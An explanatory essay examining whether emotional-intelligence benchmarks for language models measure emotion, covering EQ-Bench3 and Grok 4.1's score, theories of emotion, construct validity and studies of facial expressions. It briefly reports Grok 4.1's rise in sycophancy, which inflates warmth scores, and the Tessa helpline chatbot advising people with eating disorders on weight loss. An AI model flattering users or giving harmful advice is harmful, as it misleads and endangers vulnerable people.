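# Do emotional intelligence benchmarks for language models measure emotion?

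## What emotion tests assume

Emotional intelligence is skill with one's own and other people's emotions. Psychologists disagree over whether it is an ability or a personality trait. Those who call it an ability measure it with tasks, because people's descriptions of their own skill are unreliable. John Mayer, Peter Salovey and David Caruso developed the best-known ability model, which has four branches: perceiving emotions (such as hearing that a voice is tense), using them (such as knowing that a gloomy mood suits proofreading better than brainstorming), understanding them (such as knowing how irritation builds into rage), and managing them in oneself and in others. In the past few years, researchers and companies have begun to give similar tests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and to rank the models by score. These tests, which have fixed tasks and scoring methods,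 are called benchmarks.

xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), which announces the chatbot model of that name, reports a typical score under the heading "Emotional Intelligence". The score comes from EQ-Bench3, a set of 45 role-play scenarios, most of them three turns long with prompts written in advance. Another company's language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, grades the replies against a list of criteria and also compares different models' replies in pairs. The pairwise results determine an Elo rating, the type of rating used to rank chess players. Grok 4.1 scored 1586 and its predecessor, Grok 4, scored 1206, according to heise online's *Grok 4.1 aims to be more emotional, creative, and factually accurate*. On an ordinary Elo scale, that gap means the judge would prefer the newer model about nine times in ten, but this estimate is rough because EQ-Bench3 rescales its ratings.

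The announcement includes a sample exchange that helps show what the score of 1586 could be evidence for. A user writes that they miss their cat so much it hurts, and Grok 4.1 replies warmly about the quiet spots where the cat used to sleep and assures the user that the cat had a good life. This is a rather good reply to a bereaved person, but the user never wrote that the cat had died. They might miss the cat because they are on a long posting abroad, or because a former partner kept it.

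### Four claims

The phrase "emotional intelligence" runs together four claims about a model:

1. The labelling claim: the model picks the emotion word that most people would pick. For the cat message that is probably "grief".
2. The inference claim: the model works out what this particular person feels, which may be homesickness.
3. The helping claim: the model responds in a way that does the person some good.
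4. The feeling claim: the model has emotions itself, so that its "I'm really sorry" reports some actual sorrow.

A model can satisfy one of these and fail another. For example, a leaflet on bereavement can help a reader even though it can't infer the reader's feelings. A con artist may infer a victim's feelings exactly and use them to do harm.

Emotional intelligence benchmarks test, at most, whether a model can label emotions, infer them and respond helpfully. They cannot settle whether the model has feelings, since a model with feelings and a model without them could give the same answers. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, assume that models have no feelings. They argue that because models "lack subjective experience", researchers should measure observable competence.

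The Grok score bears mainly on the helping claim, and only indirectly, because a language model rated the replies highly but no distressed person took part. xAI also describes using AI models to grade Grok's replies during training to improve its style and personality, so AI models graded its replies in both training and the test. Sycophantic replies, which tell users what they want to hear, can also seem very warm, and The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports that the safety document published alongside the model showed a marked rise in sycophancy.

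### Three theories of what there is to recognise

Anger, relief and envy are emotion categories, kinds of emotion that have a name. Whether "anger" can be the right answer to a test question depends on what anger is, and psychologists disagree about that.

The basic emotion view holds that some emotions are distinct biological kinds, and that evolution has given all humans a small set of them (common lists have five to seven), each with a typical expression that people everywhere produce and can read. *Experiments on real-life emotions challenge Ekman's model* recounts that Paul Ekman, the view's best-known defender, asked people from a range of Western and Eastern literate cultures to choose emotion words for facial expressions and found high agreement. Holders of the view explain this agreement by saying that the words for anger in different languages name the same emotion, and that a scowl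 is a sign of it. Ekman allowed that faces can mislead, since social rules affect when people hide or exaggerate a feeling. If the view is right, whether the person in a picture is angry doesn't depend on who is looking, and test makers can use agreement among many observers as a reasonably good way to find out. Psychologists have long disputed how well the evidence about faces supports the view.

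Appraisal theorists such as Richard Lazarus and Klaus Scherer hold that an emotion arises from a pattern of appraisals, which are judgements, often fast and unspoken, of what an event means for a person's goals. These include whether the person wanted the event, whether they expected it, and whose fault it was. If two passengers miss the same flight, one may blame the taxi driver and feel angry, while the other, who had dreaded the trip, feels relieved. The event alone does not determine the emotion, but the event and the person's goals together might, so a test writer who supplies both can reason to an answer. Written stories suit this theory better than photographs do. If a story omits the goals, though, readers assume typical ones, and the test goes back to relying on what most people would say.

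Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion rejects the assumption that all cases of anger share a core. In *The Conceptual Act Theory*, which uses an earlier name for the theory, Barrett describes anger as a conceptual category whose instances fit their circumstances. Two occasions of anger need not have a facial movement or a bodily change in common. The underlying raw feeling varies only in valence (how pleasant it is) and arousal (how activated it is). *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding* summarizes the theory as saying that people make a particular emotion out of this feeling by combining what they sense in the body with what they have learned about situations. Barrett also draws on brain studies that tried to locate anger, happiness, sadness and disgust, and found activity in widely different places from one study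 to the next.

Suppose a woman in a meeting hears a colleague begin to present her work as his own. On this account, her brain is already using similar past occasions to predict what will happen next and what her body will need, and it has begun to prepare by speeding up her heart and tightening her muscles. It then checks the prediction against the sensations from her body, his voice and the faces around the table, and corrects any errors. *Understanding Emotions*, a review of research on the amygdala, explains that in this theory the prediction becomes the perception or experience once the remaining error is small. The prediction is organised by the concept of anger, which she learned from earlier episodes and from people who used the word around her. The concept gives her pounding heart its meaning (he is taking what is mine) and suggests a response, but what she does depends on where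 she is. In the meeting she smiles and asks a pointed question, while at home with her brother she would have shouted, and both responses are instances of anger. If her heart had pounded the same way just before she gave a talk, she might have experienced it as nerves.

The two camps also disagree about how far their theories conflict. van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2023), in *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions*, tried to reconcile them by arguing that basic emotion theories deal mostly with how emotions evolved and Barrett's mostly with what causes them. *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, a reply in the same journal, rejects this reconciliation. It argues that van Heijst and colleagues misrepresent Barrett's theory by splitting emotion into objective bodily states, for the basic emotion view to explain, and subjective feelings, for Barrett's theory to explain. The dispute matters for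 testing because, if the split were right, there would be an objective state for a label to match, however people interpreted that state.

The theory of constructed emotion has other critics. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out Rolls's rival theory, in which emotions are states produced by rewards and punishments, and faults Barrett for relying so much on the sensing of the body. Nobody understands well how a brain would construct emotions, either. Support for the theory has therefore relied on studies of what emotion words mean, a limitation that *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding* points out.

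### How constructed emotion cuts both ways

Barrett's theory of emotion provides a good argument for distrusting emotion benchmarks. Under this theory, an expression has no single correct label independent of who perceives it. For example, when an angry woman smiles in a meeting, the smile is part of her anger, but her colleague sees politeness, and a friend who knows her well may see the anger. A test that marks "happy" as the correct answer for that smile records a convention. A model needs only label matching to do well on such a test, which means choosing the emotion word that people conventionally pair with a face, voice or story, regardless of what anyone felt. The argument supports only the claim that these tests measure labelling.

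Yet the same theory makes learned concepts central to perceiving emotion. According to *Putting Emotional Memories in Context*, people get these concepts from their own past experience, from other people, or from both. Much of what they get from other people comes through language. Gendron and Barrett (2018) describe emotion perception as a stream of synchronised conceptualisations between two individuals, which language supports and shapes. If they are right, a model that has learned when people speak of anger, and how they distinguish it from resentment, already has a good part of what human perceivers use. The objection that a model has learned only the words is weaker for a constructionist than for someone who holds the basic emotion view, in which the words are labels for something that exists without them.

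The concession has limits. Synchronising requires two people who adjust to each other, and with a single multiple-choice question, there is no other person to adjust to. Whether a system without a body can have emotion concepts at all is also disputed.

### Evidence that a test measures what its name says

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the thing it is named after. Psychologists developed the idea for things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language model benchmarks, which have construct validity to the degree that their scores are evidence for claims about what they are meant to measure.

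Content evidence concerns how well a test covers what it is meant to measure. A test that consisted only of naming the emotions in faces would cover one of the four branches of emotional intelligence. Lv and colleagues based their benchmark, FACET, on the four-branch model. It has 480 expert-written items in English and Chinese, with tasks that range from spotting a hidden emotion to keeping up a comforting conversation, but the branch of using emotions is hard to find among them. That may be unavoidable, since this branch concerns how a mood helps one's own thinking, and Lv and colleagues hold that models have no moods.

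Evidence about response process concerns how the test-taker reaches an answer. Suppose a story ends with a man slamming a door and a model answers "anger". The model may have worked out what the man wanted and who stood in his way, it may have associated slammed doors with anger, or the question and its answer may have been in its training data. It gets the same mark in each case. Bean and colleagues argue that for many abilities, how a model reaches an answer matters as much as the answer itself, and they warn that memorising even closely related material can undermine a result.

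Convergent evidence is agreement between tests of the same thing. The two parts of FACET ranked GPT-5 and Kimi-K2, a Chinese model, in opposite orders. On the English questions with fixed answers, GPT-5 got 53.8 per cent right and Kimi-K2 46.9 per cent. In open-ended emotional dialogue, rated by comparing replies in pairs, Kimi-K2 came first of nine models and GPT-5 eighth. Lv and colleagues conclude that emotional intelligence in models is fragmented, but the results are equally consistent with the two parts measuring different things, one close to the labelling claim and the other to the helping claim.

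Discriminant evidence shows that a test does not merely measure something else, such as vocabulary. The first version of EQ-Bench (Paech, 2023) asks models to predict how intensely characters in a dialogue feel various emotions. Its scores correlated at r = 0.97 with scores on MMLU, a benchmark that spans many subjects, so MMLU scores statistically account for about 94 per cent of the variation in EQ-Bench scores (0.97 squared). Paech took this as a sign that the two may capture similar aspects of broad intelligence. The paper's abstract also reports that EQ-Bench discriminates well between models. This means that their scores spread out, which can happen on a test of almost anything, so it is not discriminant evidence.

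Correlations across models are hard to interpret, however, because a model's size strongly predicts its performance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) argues that this effect is so strong that statistical estimates of separate abilities tend to reflect size instead, a problem with no equivalent in human populations. Two unrelated skills can correlate across a mix of small and large models, much as shoe size correlates with reading ability in a school with pupils from five to fifteen. The 0.97 correlation therefore leaves EQ-Bench without discriminant evidence, but does not prove that it is only a test of general ability. The effect of size also makes agreement between any two emotion tests less impressive. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size affects abilities, and abilities and measurement error together determine scores. On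 results from a public leaderboard, this statistical model fitted better than the factor models that psychologists use. It also predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than observational scaling laws, a computer science method that condenses a model's known benchmark scores into a few summary numbers and predicts its other scores from those.

Criterion evidence comes from comparing test scores with an outside fact, the criterion, such as whether people who confide in a higher-scoring model feel less alone a week later. *Theory Trace Card* (Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues, 2026) opens with a case that shows why this evidence is needed. In May 2023 the National Eating Disorder Association, a US charity, withdrew its helpline chatbot Tessa after it gave people with eating disorders advice about weight loss and daily calorie deficits. The paper cites no benchmark score for Tessa,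 so the case does not show a high-scoring model failing in practice, but a useful score would have to predict failures of this kind.

### Where the right answer comes from

Scoring a test requires an answer key, meaning whoever or whatever determines the correct answers. Emotion benchmarks use five kinds.

The most common answer key is majority opinion. GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments, uses labels that human annotators chose from 27 emotion categories plus "neutral", and a model scores by agreeing with them. Other keys come from experts. In one FACET item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature but offers no suggestions, and the junior asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models answered that the junior felt grievance, but the experts' key lists aversion or dissatisfaction. A key can also come from a theory. The OCC model, an appraisal scheme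 popular in computing, defines disappointment as displeasure when a hoped-for event fails to happen, so disappointment is the correct answer for any story that meets that definition. Some benchmarks instead use the person's own report. *Introducing AttuneBench*, a page by the makers of one such benchmark, argues that only the participant in a conversation knows what they felt and what response they wanted. Finally, another model can judge the responses, as Claude Sonnet 3.7 does for EQ-Bench3.

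The choice of answer key limits which claims a score can support. The labelling claim is only about agreement with a majority, so a majority key tests it directly. The inference claim is harder to test because it concerns what a particular person felt, and the junior colleague in the FACET item is invented, so nobody can ask them. For invented characters, the key can only come from other people's opinions, a theory or a model. A defender of such tests could reply that reading invented people well is a real skill, which novelists and their readers use all the time, and that it should carry over to real people. That may be true, but it is a prediction about a criterion and needs to be checked.

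### How often benchmark makers argue for validity

Bean and colleagues examined how well the makers of language-model benchmarks, not only those about emotion, support their claims about what the benchmarks measure. They narrowed 46,114 articles from six leading conferences to 445 that introduced a benchmark, which 29 experts then coded using a shared list of questions. Of these articles, 78.2 per cent defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8 per cent of the definitions concerned a contested concept, with many possible definitions or no clear one. Only 53.4 per cent offered evidence of construct validity, and even a suggestion that the design better captured users' intentions counted as evidence. About a third compared models with a human baseline. Only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest had no formal way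 to tell a real difference between two models from noise.

Coding the articles involved judgement, and agreement was moderate on the 46 articles that two reviewers coded (a kappa of 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also left out audio and video benchmarks and any that companies released without going through a conference. Still, one of its recommendations applies directly to emotional intelligence: a concept with several parts should have each part measured separately, which a single Elo score does not do.

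Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues argue that nobody can judge whether a test measures empathy without first stating what empathy consists of, and that many tests of social abilities leave this unstated. People then mistake success on a narrow task for a broad ability, an effect the paper calls a validity illusion. It proposes a short form, the Theory Trace Card, on which a benchmark's makers write down the theory they rely on, the components of it that the test exercises, the task and its scoring, and which conclusions a score does and does not support.

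One example card describes an imaginary empathy test in which a model reads a short description of someone's situation and picks an emotion label from a closed list. The theory on the card divides empathy into sharing the other person's feeling, distinguishing oneself from the other person, taking their perspective, and regulating emotion. The example counts the test as exercising only perspective taking. Even that seems generous, since a model could get the same answers right by matching descriptions to labels, without taking anyone's perspective. Without evidence of how the model reaches its answers, the score supports only the claim that it can label emotions.

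Filling in cards for existing benchmarks shows how much theory the benchmarks lack. In EmpatheticDialogues, a model replies to a person who describes an experience tied to one of 32 emotion labels, and human raters judge whether the reply shows understanding. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues found no psychological theory of empathy behind the benchmark, only a working notion of an "empathetic response", so they chose an appraisal theory as the nearest fit. The card therefore reflects their theory more than that of the benchmark's creators. They accept that different people may fill in the same card differently, and they see this as an advantage because it makes the disagreement visible.

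They also quote EmotionBench, which defines empathy in language models as "how their feelings change when presented with specific situations". This definition claims that models have feelings, but the test can collect only their answers. A card would not rule out such wording. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues concede that the card takes its vocabulary from theories of human minds and cannot show whether that vocabulary suits a machine.

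## Matching faces to emotion words

A face test shows a photograph, such as one of a man with lowered brows and tight lips, and asks which emotion he is expressing, usually from a short list of words. Psychologists have used such tests for more than fifty years, and anyone can now give the same photographs to a language model that accepts images. When the answer key is the majority opinion, the test maker doesn't need to know what the man felt. If he was posing, he may have felt little. Psychologists have gathered a great deal of evidence on whether agreement about such pictures reflects anyone's emotions.

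### Reliability, specificity and generalizability

The journal *Psychological Science in the Public Interest* asked five senior scientists from psychology, neuroscience, engineering and computer science to examine that evidence. Barrett, one of the five, recalls in The Wall Street Journal that they "began with opposing views". Their review, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), examines what they call the common view, that a distinctive set of facial movements signals each emotion category well enough for an observer to identify the emotion. They found this view in posters for preschool children, in the training of US airport security staff and in commercial software. Microsoft's website at the time described the emotions its software detected as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions".

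The review evaluates the common view on three criteria. Reliability is whether people make the same facial movements each time they feel the same kind of emotion, as they would if they scowled nearly every time they were angry. Specificity is whether they make those movements only when they feel that emotion, so someone who scowls over a crossword puzzle lowers the specificity of scowling as a sign of anger. Generalizability is whether the pattern holds across situations and cultures.

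Barrett and colleagues ask these questions separately about expression production (what people's faces do during an emotion) and emotion perception (what observers read into a face). Observers could all agree that a man with folded arms is hostile when he is just feeling cold. Proponents of the basic emotion view have nevertheless used perception studies as evidence about production, reasoning that making and reading expressions evolved together as one signalling system. The two camps disagree about whether this happened, among other things.

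Observers agree about what a scowl means much more often than angry people scowl. On a scale that basic emotion researchers suggested for perception studies, agreement of 70 per cent or more is strong, 40 to 69 per cent is moderate and 20 to 39 per cent is weak. According to the meta-analytic evidence in the review, people scowl in about 30 per cent of instances of anger, which is weak. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) cites a similar result for six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise). Across 76 studies with 4,487 participants, the predicted face appeared in an average of 22 per cent of emotional episodes, and its presence correlated at 0.31 with measures of the emotion. When Western participants match posed faces to a list of words, they choose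 the expected word about 85 per cent of the time, which is strong.

Barrett and colleagues accept that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, and that facial movements matter for communication. Proponents of the basic emotion view allow for variation around the typical face, and they attribute larger departures to social rules, attempts to control the emotion and cultural "dialects". They also read the averages more favourably than Barrett and colleagues do. In a 2023 reply to a meta-analysis of this kind, Witkower, Rule and Tracy argued that emotions do reliably co-occur with the predicted signals. A correlation of 0.31 is respectable by the standards of psychology, so the two sides can disagree about whether much the same numbers are large. Whether a correlation of that size is sufficient depends on its use, since it is enough to show that a link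 exists but not enough for an employer to conclude from a face that a particular job applicant is angry.

### How a list of words raises agreement

Part of the gap between 30 and 85 per cent comes from the format of the tests. Suppose a hundred people see a photograph of a scowl and write down whatever comes to mind. Forty-five write "angry" or something close to it, 25 write "concentrating", 15 "confused", 10 "squinting at the sun" and 5 "in pain". Agreement on anger is 45 per cent. Another hundred people, with the same range of opinions, see the photograph with six words underneath: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise.

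The list supplies the concepts, so even the ten people who saw only a man in bright light now have to think about emotion. The list also leaves out the answers that 55 of the hundred would have given, so those people must choose the nearest word available. For most of them that will be anger, since a man who is concentrating looks more angry than happy or surprised. If 40 of the 55 choose it, agreement rises to 85 per cent, although nobody thinks anything different about the face. The disagreement is also lost, because the score sheet records that 85 people "recognised anger" but not that 25 saw concentration.

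A participant can also eliminate options from one question to the next. Someone who has already used "happiness" for the smile and "sadness" for the pout has fewer words left for the wrinkled nose, and may choose "disgust" without knowing what the face means. Anyone who can tell a pleasant face from an unpleasant one will also match the smile correctly, because happiness is the only clearly pleasant category of the usual six.

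Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues (2020), in *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, trace the practice of giving participants emotion words back to Darwin. When Darwin asked people to label photographs of expressions in their own words, their answers varied a good deal. In questions he sent to colleagues and missionaries abroad, he named the emotion himself, asking for instance whether shame makes people blush. Most later researchers have supplied the words too. Gendron and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers invented emotion categories and sounds to go with them. Participants in several cultures, choosing from a list, matched the sounds to the categories well enough to make the invented emotions look universal. The format can therefore produce apparent universality where none exists, though this doesn't show that it did so in the classic studies of faces.

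Free labelling, in which people use their own words, also has faults. Someone has to decide whether "upset" counts as sadness. It also puts speakers of languages with few emotion words at a disadvantage, and people may recognise an expression without being able to name it. Low agreement in free labelling can therefore understate what people perceive, while high agreement in forced choice can overstate it. The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, widely used in autism research, also relies on forced choice.

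### The Hadza studies

Gendron and colleagues used both methods with the Hadza, a people of northern Tanzania who then lived mostly on wild plants, honey and game. One version of the basic emotion view holds that facial expressions evolved to help hunter-gatherers on the African savannah deal with dangers such as predators and spoiled food. If so, present-day hunter-gatherers in a similar landscape should recognize the expressions easily. Gendron and colleagues stress that the Hadza are a contemporary people and not a relic of the Stone Age, but most participants had no formal schooling and none had previously taken part in a study of emotion perception.

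In the first study, 43 Hadza adults and 45 adults in the United States saw six posed faces and said, in their own words, what each person was feeling. US participants gave the expected emotion word or a synonym 73 per cent of the time on average, and Hadza participants 24 per cent.

| Posed face | Expected word | Hadza | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scowl | anger | 67% | 69% |
| Smile | happiness | 44% | 78% |
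| Wide eyes | surprise | 15% | 76% |
| Pout | sadness | 12% | 76% |
| Wide-eyed gasp | fear | 7% | 67% |
| Wrinkled nose | disgust | 0% | 69% |

In the US column, people who grew up with the same emotion concepts agree on the expected word even without a list to choose from. The list is therefore not the only source of agreement.

The two groups differ by only two percentage points on the scowl, but this is weaker evidence for universality than it first appears. Hadza participants also used their word for anger for the pout (26 per cent), the gasp (21 per cent) and the wrinkled nose (17 per cent), so the word was reliable for scowls but not specific to them. Gendron and colleagues suggest that the Hadza may use their word for anger broadly, since a dictionary of their language contains only about 21 words that clearly refer to mental states, or that they may express anger with many different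 faces.

About half of the Hadza participants' answers included what the person was doing, compared with 6 per cent of the US answers. For instance, 58 per cent of the Hadza participants said that the smiling person was smiling or laughing, and 42 per cent said that the pouting person was crying. A defender of universality could fairly object that people who say "crying" have recognised the sadness, so the 12 per cent in the table is too low. Gendron and colleagues reply that naming an action doesn't show that the speaker has inferred an emotion. These data can't settle the disagreement about the pout. The objection is weaker for disgust, because none of the Hadza participants mentioned smell or vomiting when they saw the wrinkled nose, and 17 per cent thought that the person was crying.

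The second study tested forced choice under the most favorable conditions. 54 Hadza and 48 US adults heard a short story that included an emotion word, then chose the matching face from two photographs, so guessing would give 50 per cent. What the task tested depended on the wrong photograph. If a story about anger comes with a scowl and a smile, the listener only needs to pick the unpleasant face. But a scowl and a wide-eyed gasp are both unpleasant and highly activated, so the listener can't tell them apart by valence or arousal.

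When the two faces differed in both valence and arousal, Hadza participants chose the expected one with an estimated probability of 80 per cent. When the faces matched on both, this fell to 64 per cent. The US figures were 90 and 87 per cent. A standard correction for guessing is (*p* − 1/*k*) ÷ (1 − 1/*k*), where *k* is the number of options and *p* is the proportion correct. With two photographs, it reduces the Hadza figures to 60 and 28 per cent. In free labelling, the scowl, the gasp and the wrinkled nose, which were the target faces in the matched trials, averaged 25 per cent agreement among the Hadza. Forced choice therefore finds about as much agreement as free labelling when participants can't use valence and the score is corrected for guessing. The correction is crude, though, because it assumes that people either know the answer or guess blindly.

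Some agreement remained on the harder trials. Hadza participants chose the gasp for fear 72 per cent of the time and the scowl for anger 61 per cent of the time, both above chance. The 59 per cent result for disgust was not clearly above chance. Among people with no schooling and little Swahili, only fear stayed above chance, at an estimated 65 per cent. Gendron and colleagues discount the fear result because neither their own free-labelling study nor research in other small societies replicated it. That seems reasonable, though someone who believes in universal expressions could take the fear result as modest support.

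Both studies used photographs of Westerners posing emotions, and the researchers kept only those that at least 75 per cent of a US sample rated as portraying the intended emotion. The studies therefore tested whether the Hadza share American conventions about posed faces, but not how well the Hadza read one another. This is the right comparison for judging an answer key, because many picture sets also use posed faces and observers' labels.

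Earlier evidence from small societies was well known but limited. Gendron and colleagues count only three papers before 2008 that tested the usual categories in such societies, all between 1969 and 1971 and all with forced choice. Eleven more experiments followed before the Hadza studies. Four supported universality, three of them with forced choice, and the other seven found substantial variation in how people interpreted the faces.

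### Professional actors

Most pictures of posed emotion show untrained people responding to a single prompt, such as having been insulted and being very angry about it. A prompt with so little detail encourages stereotyped expressions. Le Mau and colleagues wanted faces from people who are good at conveying emotion in particular circumstances, so they used two books by the photographer Howard Schatz in which professional actors perform detailed scenarios. In one scenario, a biker walks out of a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his motorcycle.

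The researchers used 604 of the photographs. To find out which emotion each scenario called for, they asked 839 people to rate the written scenarios, without the pictures, for 13 emotion categories. Three trained coders then recorded the actors' facial movements with the Facial Action Coding System, which gives each visible movement a number, such as 4 for lowering the brow and 7 for tightening the eyelids.

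The next step was to compare each pose with the face the basic emotion view predicts. The score is twice the number of movements the two faces share, divided by the number in the pose plus the number in the predicted face, so it runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. One proposed face for anger combines a lowered brow, raised upper lids, tightened lids and tightened lips. If an actor lowers the brow, tightens the lids, parts the lips and drops the jaw, two of the four movements match, and the score is (2 × 2) ÷ (4 + 4), or 0.5.

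For most categories the median reliability score was below 0.4, which Le Mau and colleagues class as weak. Happiness reached 0.50, and fear and surprise 0.44 each. Awe scored higher, but only two scenarios fell into that category. Specificity was the share of matching poses that came from scenarios of the right category. Only fear, happiness and surprise were moderate on both measures. Anger had the highest specificity, at 0.52, but its reliability was weak because the actors so often did something other than scowl.

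Le Mau and colleagues found that the actors matched the predicted faces no more closely when they looked only at the 444 most intense scenarios. The average rate of false positives, where the face predicted for one emotion appeared in a scenario from another category, rose from 58 to 77 per cent. One likely reason is that the intense scenarios tended to evoke several emotions at once.

The words "weak" and "moderate" deserve some caution because their thresholds come from studies that counted how many people agreed on a label, while Le Mau and colleagues apply them to the overlap between sets of muscle movements. An overlap of 0.44 doesn't mean that 44 per cent of actors made the face. Still photographs also omit movement, and actors may avoid the obvious face because it is a cliché. Nobody recorded what the actors felt. Raters judged which emotion each written scenario would evoke, and the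 study assigned that emotion to the photograph, so the study itself relies on labels as its answer key. It shows that skilled people convey anger convincingly in many ways, but it is weaker evidence about the faces of people who are really angry.

In a second part of the study, 842 people rated the photographs alone, and another 845 rated them together with the scenarios. Ratings of the face in its scenario correlated at a median of 0.84 with other people's ratings of the scenario alone, but at only 0.66 with ratings of the face alone. People who knew the scenario based their ratings mostly on it, although the face still contributed. When a model receives a picture with a caption, a good score may therefore come largely from the caption. Removing the caption avoids this problem but also takes away the information people mostly rely on when they have it.

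### From a scowl to anger

The disagreement over whether faces are informative becomes easier to handle with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once someone has seen its possible effect:

P(anger | scowl) = P(scowl | anger) × P(anger) ÷ P(scowl)

The first term on the right is the reliability of scowling. Le Mau and colleagues found that actors scowled in about 30 per cent of anger scenarios, the same rate that meta-analysis has found for people in general. The other figures below are invented.

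If an office worker is angry in 100 of 1,000 moments and scowls in 30 per cent of those 100, anger produces 30 scowls. If the worker also scowls in 5 per cent of the other 900 moments, because they are concentrating, puzzled or short-sighted, that adds 45 scowls. Anger then accounts for 30 of the 75 scowls, so the probability that a scowling worker is angry is 40 per cent.

The scowl was good evidence of anger. Scowls are six times as common in anger as outside it, so seeing one raised the probability of anger from 10 to 40 per cent. But an observer who concludes "angry" from every scowl will still be wrong 60 per cent of the time. The absence of a scowl is only weak evidence against anger. Of the remaining 925 moments, 70 are angry ones, so the probability falls only from 10 to about 8 per cent.

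If the same people are in a heated argument and are angry half the time, a thousand moments yield 150 angry scowls and 25 others, so the probability that a scowl means anger is 86 per cent. In an examination hall, where perhaps 1 per cent of moments are angry and people scowl in 20 per cent of the rest because they are concentrating, a thousand moments yield 3 angry scowls and 198 others, and the probability is about 1.5 per cent. The reliability of scowling is 30 per cent in all three places. The probability changes with how common anger is and how often people scowl for other reasons, and an observer learns about both from the situation.

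This also affects how to read the actors study. Half of the actors' scowls went with anger scenarios, but about one in five of the scenarios (128 of 604) were anger scenarios. With fewer of them, the same acting would have produced a lower figure. A scowl is a much more reliable sign of anger in a typical set of posed photographs. If every picture labelled "anger" shows a scowl and no other picture does, a scowl in that set always means anger, because whoever assembled the set chose the pictures that way. A model can score 100 per cent on such pictures and still be wrong about most scowls in the office.

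### Faces in millions of videos

The best evidence for the other side comes from studies that did not use posed photographs. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, Cowen and Keltner (2020) used deep neural networks, programs that learn patterns from many examples, to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries. They tested whether 16 types of facial expression appeared more often in some contexts, such as weddings or sporting competitions, than in others. Each type had its own pattern of associations with contexts, and 70 per cent of this pattern was the same across 12 regions of the world. Regions differed in how often people made each expression, partly because different contexts were prominent in them. Keltner told Yasmin Anwar of UC Berkeley that the result supports Darwin's theory that "expressing emotion in our faces is universal among humans".

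This study uses context as its criterion, so it does not depend on asking people to pose, on a translated questionnaire or on a list of words put to the people in the videos. The researchers found the same associations between facial movements and events on several continents. This rules out a more extreme critique than the 2019 review made, namely that facial movements vary so freely with the person and the moment that they have no stable relation to events.

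But the context doesn't establish which emotion a person feels. Some wedding guests smile because they are happy, others because someone is pointing a camera at them, and others may be hiding a different feeling. Either a custom of smiling at weddings or a universal expression of joy would produce the association between smiles and weddings. The people in the videos could also have learned some of their expressions from the same films and television programmes.

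In a comment that *Nature* published alongside the study, Barrett questioned how far it settles the question of universality. From the standpoint of constructed emotion, the labels are an obvious weak point. A network learns to call a movement "triumph" or "disappointment" from examples that people have labelled. English speakers in India supplied 342,546 ratings of 247,292 video clips for one such network, which the same research group used in a later study. When this network finds "triumph" at football matches, it has found the kind of movement that these raters call triumph.

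The association doesn't depend on the 16 names. If they are replaced with numbers, expression number 9 still turns up in similar contexts around the world. The labels may therefore pick out real patterns of movement even if they are open to dispute as descriptions of feeling. But defenders who make this argument can no longer infer the emotion from the pattern, because "number 9" doesn't describe what the person felt.

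### Observers' labels and people's own reports

Other studies use observers' labels as the criterion. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 5,833 people in six countries to imitate facial expressions from 4,659 photographs and to rate each one, in their own language, for 48 emotions and mental states. A neural network trained to predict these ratings from facial movements alone identified 28 distinct dimensions of meaning. People clearly see more in one another's faces than six posed expressions can convey. However, the result concerns perception and can't show that the people in the original photographs felt what the raters saw. Observers' ratings are the right criterion for a model that has to know how other people will interpret a frown.

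To connect faces with feelings, researchers have to ask people what they felt. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) showed 2,185 short, evocative videos, including births, accidents, practical jokes and landscapes, to participants mostly in North America, Europe and Japan. The participants recorded their own faces by webcam, then reported what they had felt by choosing from 34 emotion categories and rating the intensity of each. This produced 45,231 recordings. Several of the researchers, including Alan Cowen, work at Hume AI, a company that builds emotion-measuring software, and Barrett co-wrote the Hadza and actors studies, so each side has largely been testing its own theory.

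Human raters and a neural network described each viewer's recorded expression, and a statistical model used these descriptions to predict the feelings that each video evoked. Predictions based on one person's recording correlated with the average reported experience at only 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. Averaging expressions over enough viewers raised the correlations to 0.70 and 0.80.

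Averaging helps because people react differently to the same video. One US recording captured only 14.5 per cent of the relevant variation in the average US expression, and the other 85.5 per cent was noise. Noise from different people tends to cancel out, so the ratio of signal to noise grows in proportion to the number of recordings. By the formula that Cowen and colleagues use, ten recordings capture about 63 per cent of the relevant variation and twenty about 77 per cent. A film studio could therefore use this method to learn from the faces of a preview audience whether a scene is funny, but it would learn little about whether a particular viewer was amused.

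Cowen and colleagues separated 21 kinds of reported experience and found that average expressions could distinguish at least 12 dimensions among them, which is hard to reconcile with any theory that faces convey only valence and arousal. Some of the dimensions combined feelings that emotion tests usually separate, pairing fear with anxiety, joy with relief and, more surprisingly, sadness with anger. Many face tests have separate answers for "sad" and "angry", but faces did not distinguish the two in this dataset, the largest collection of reactions with self-reports.

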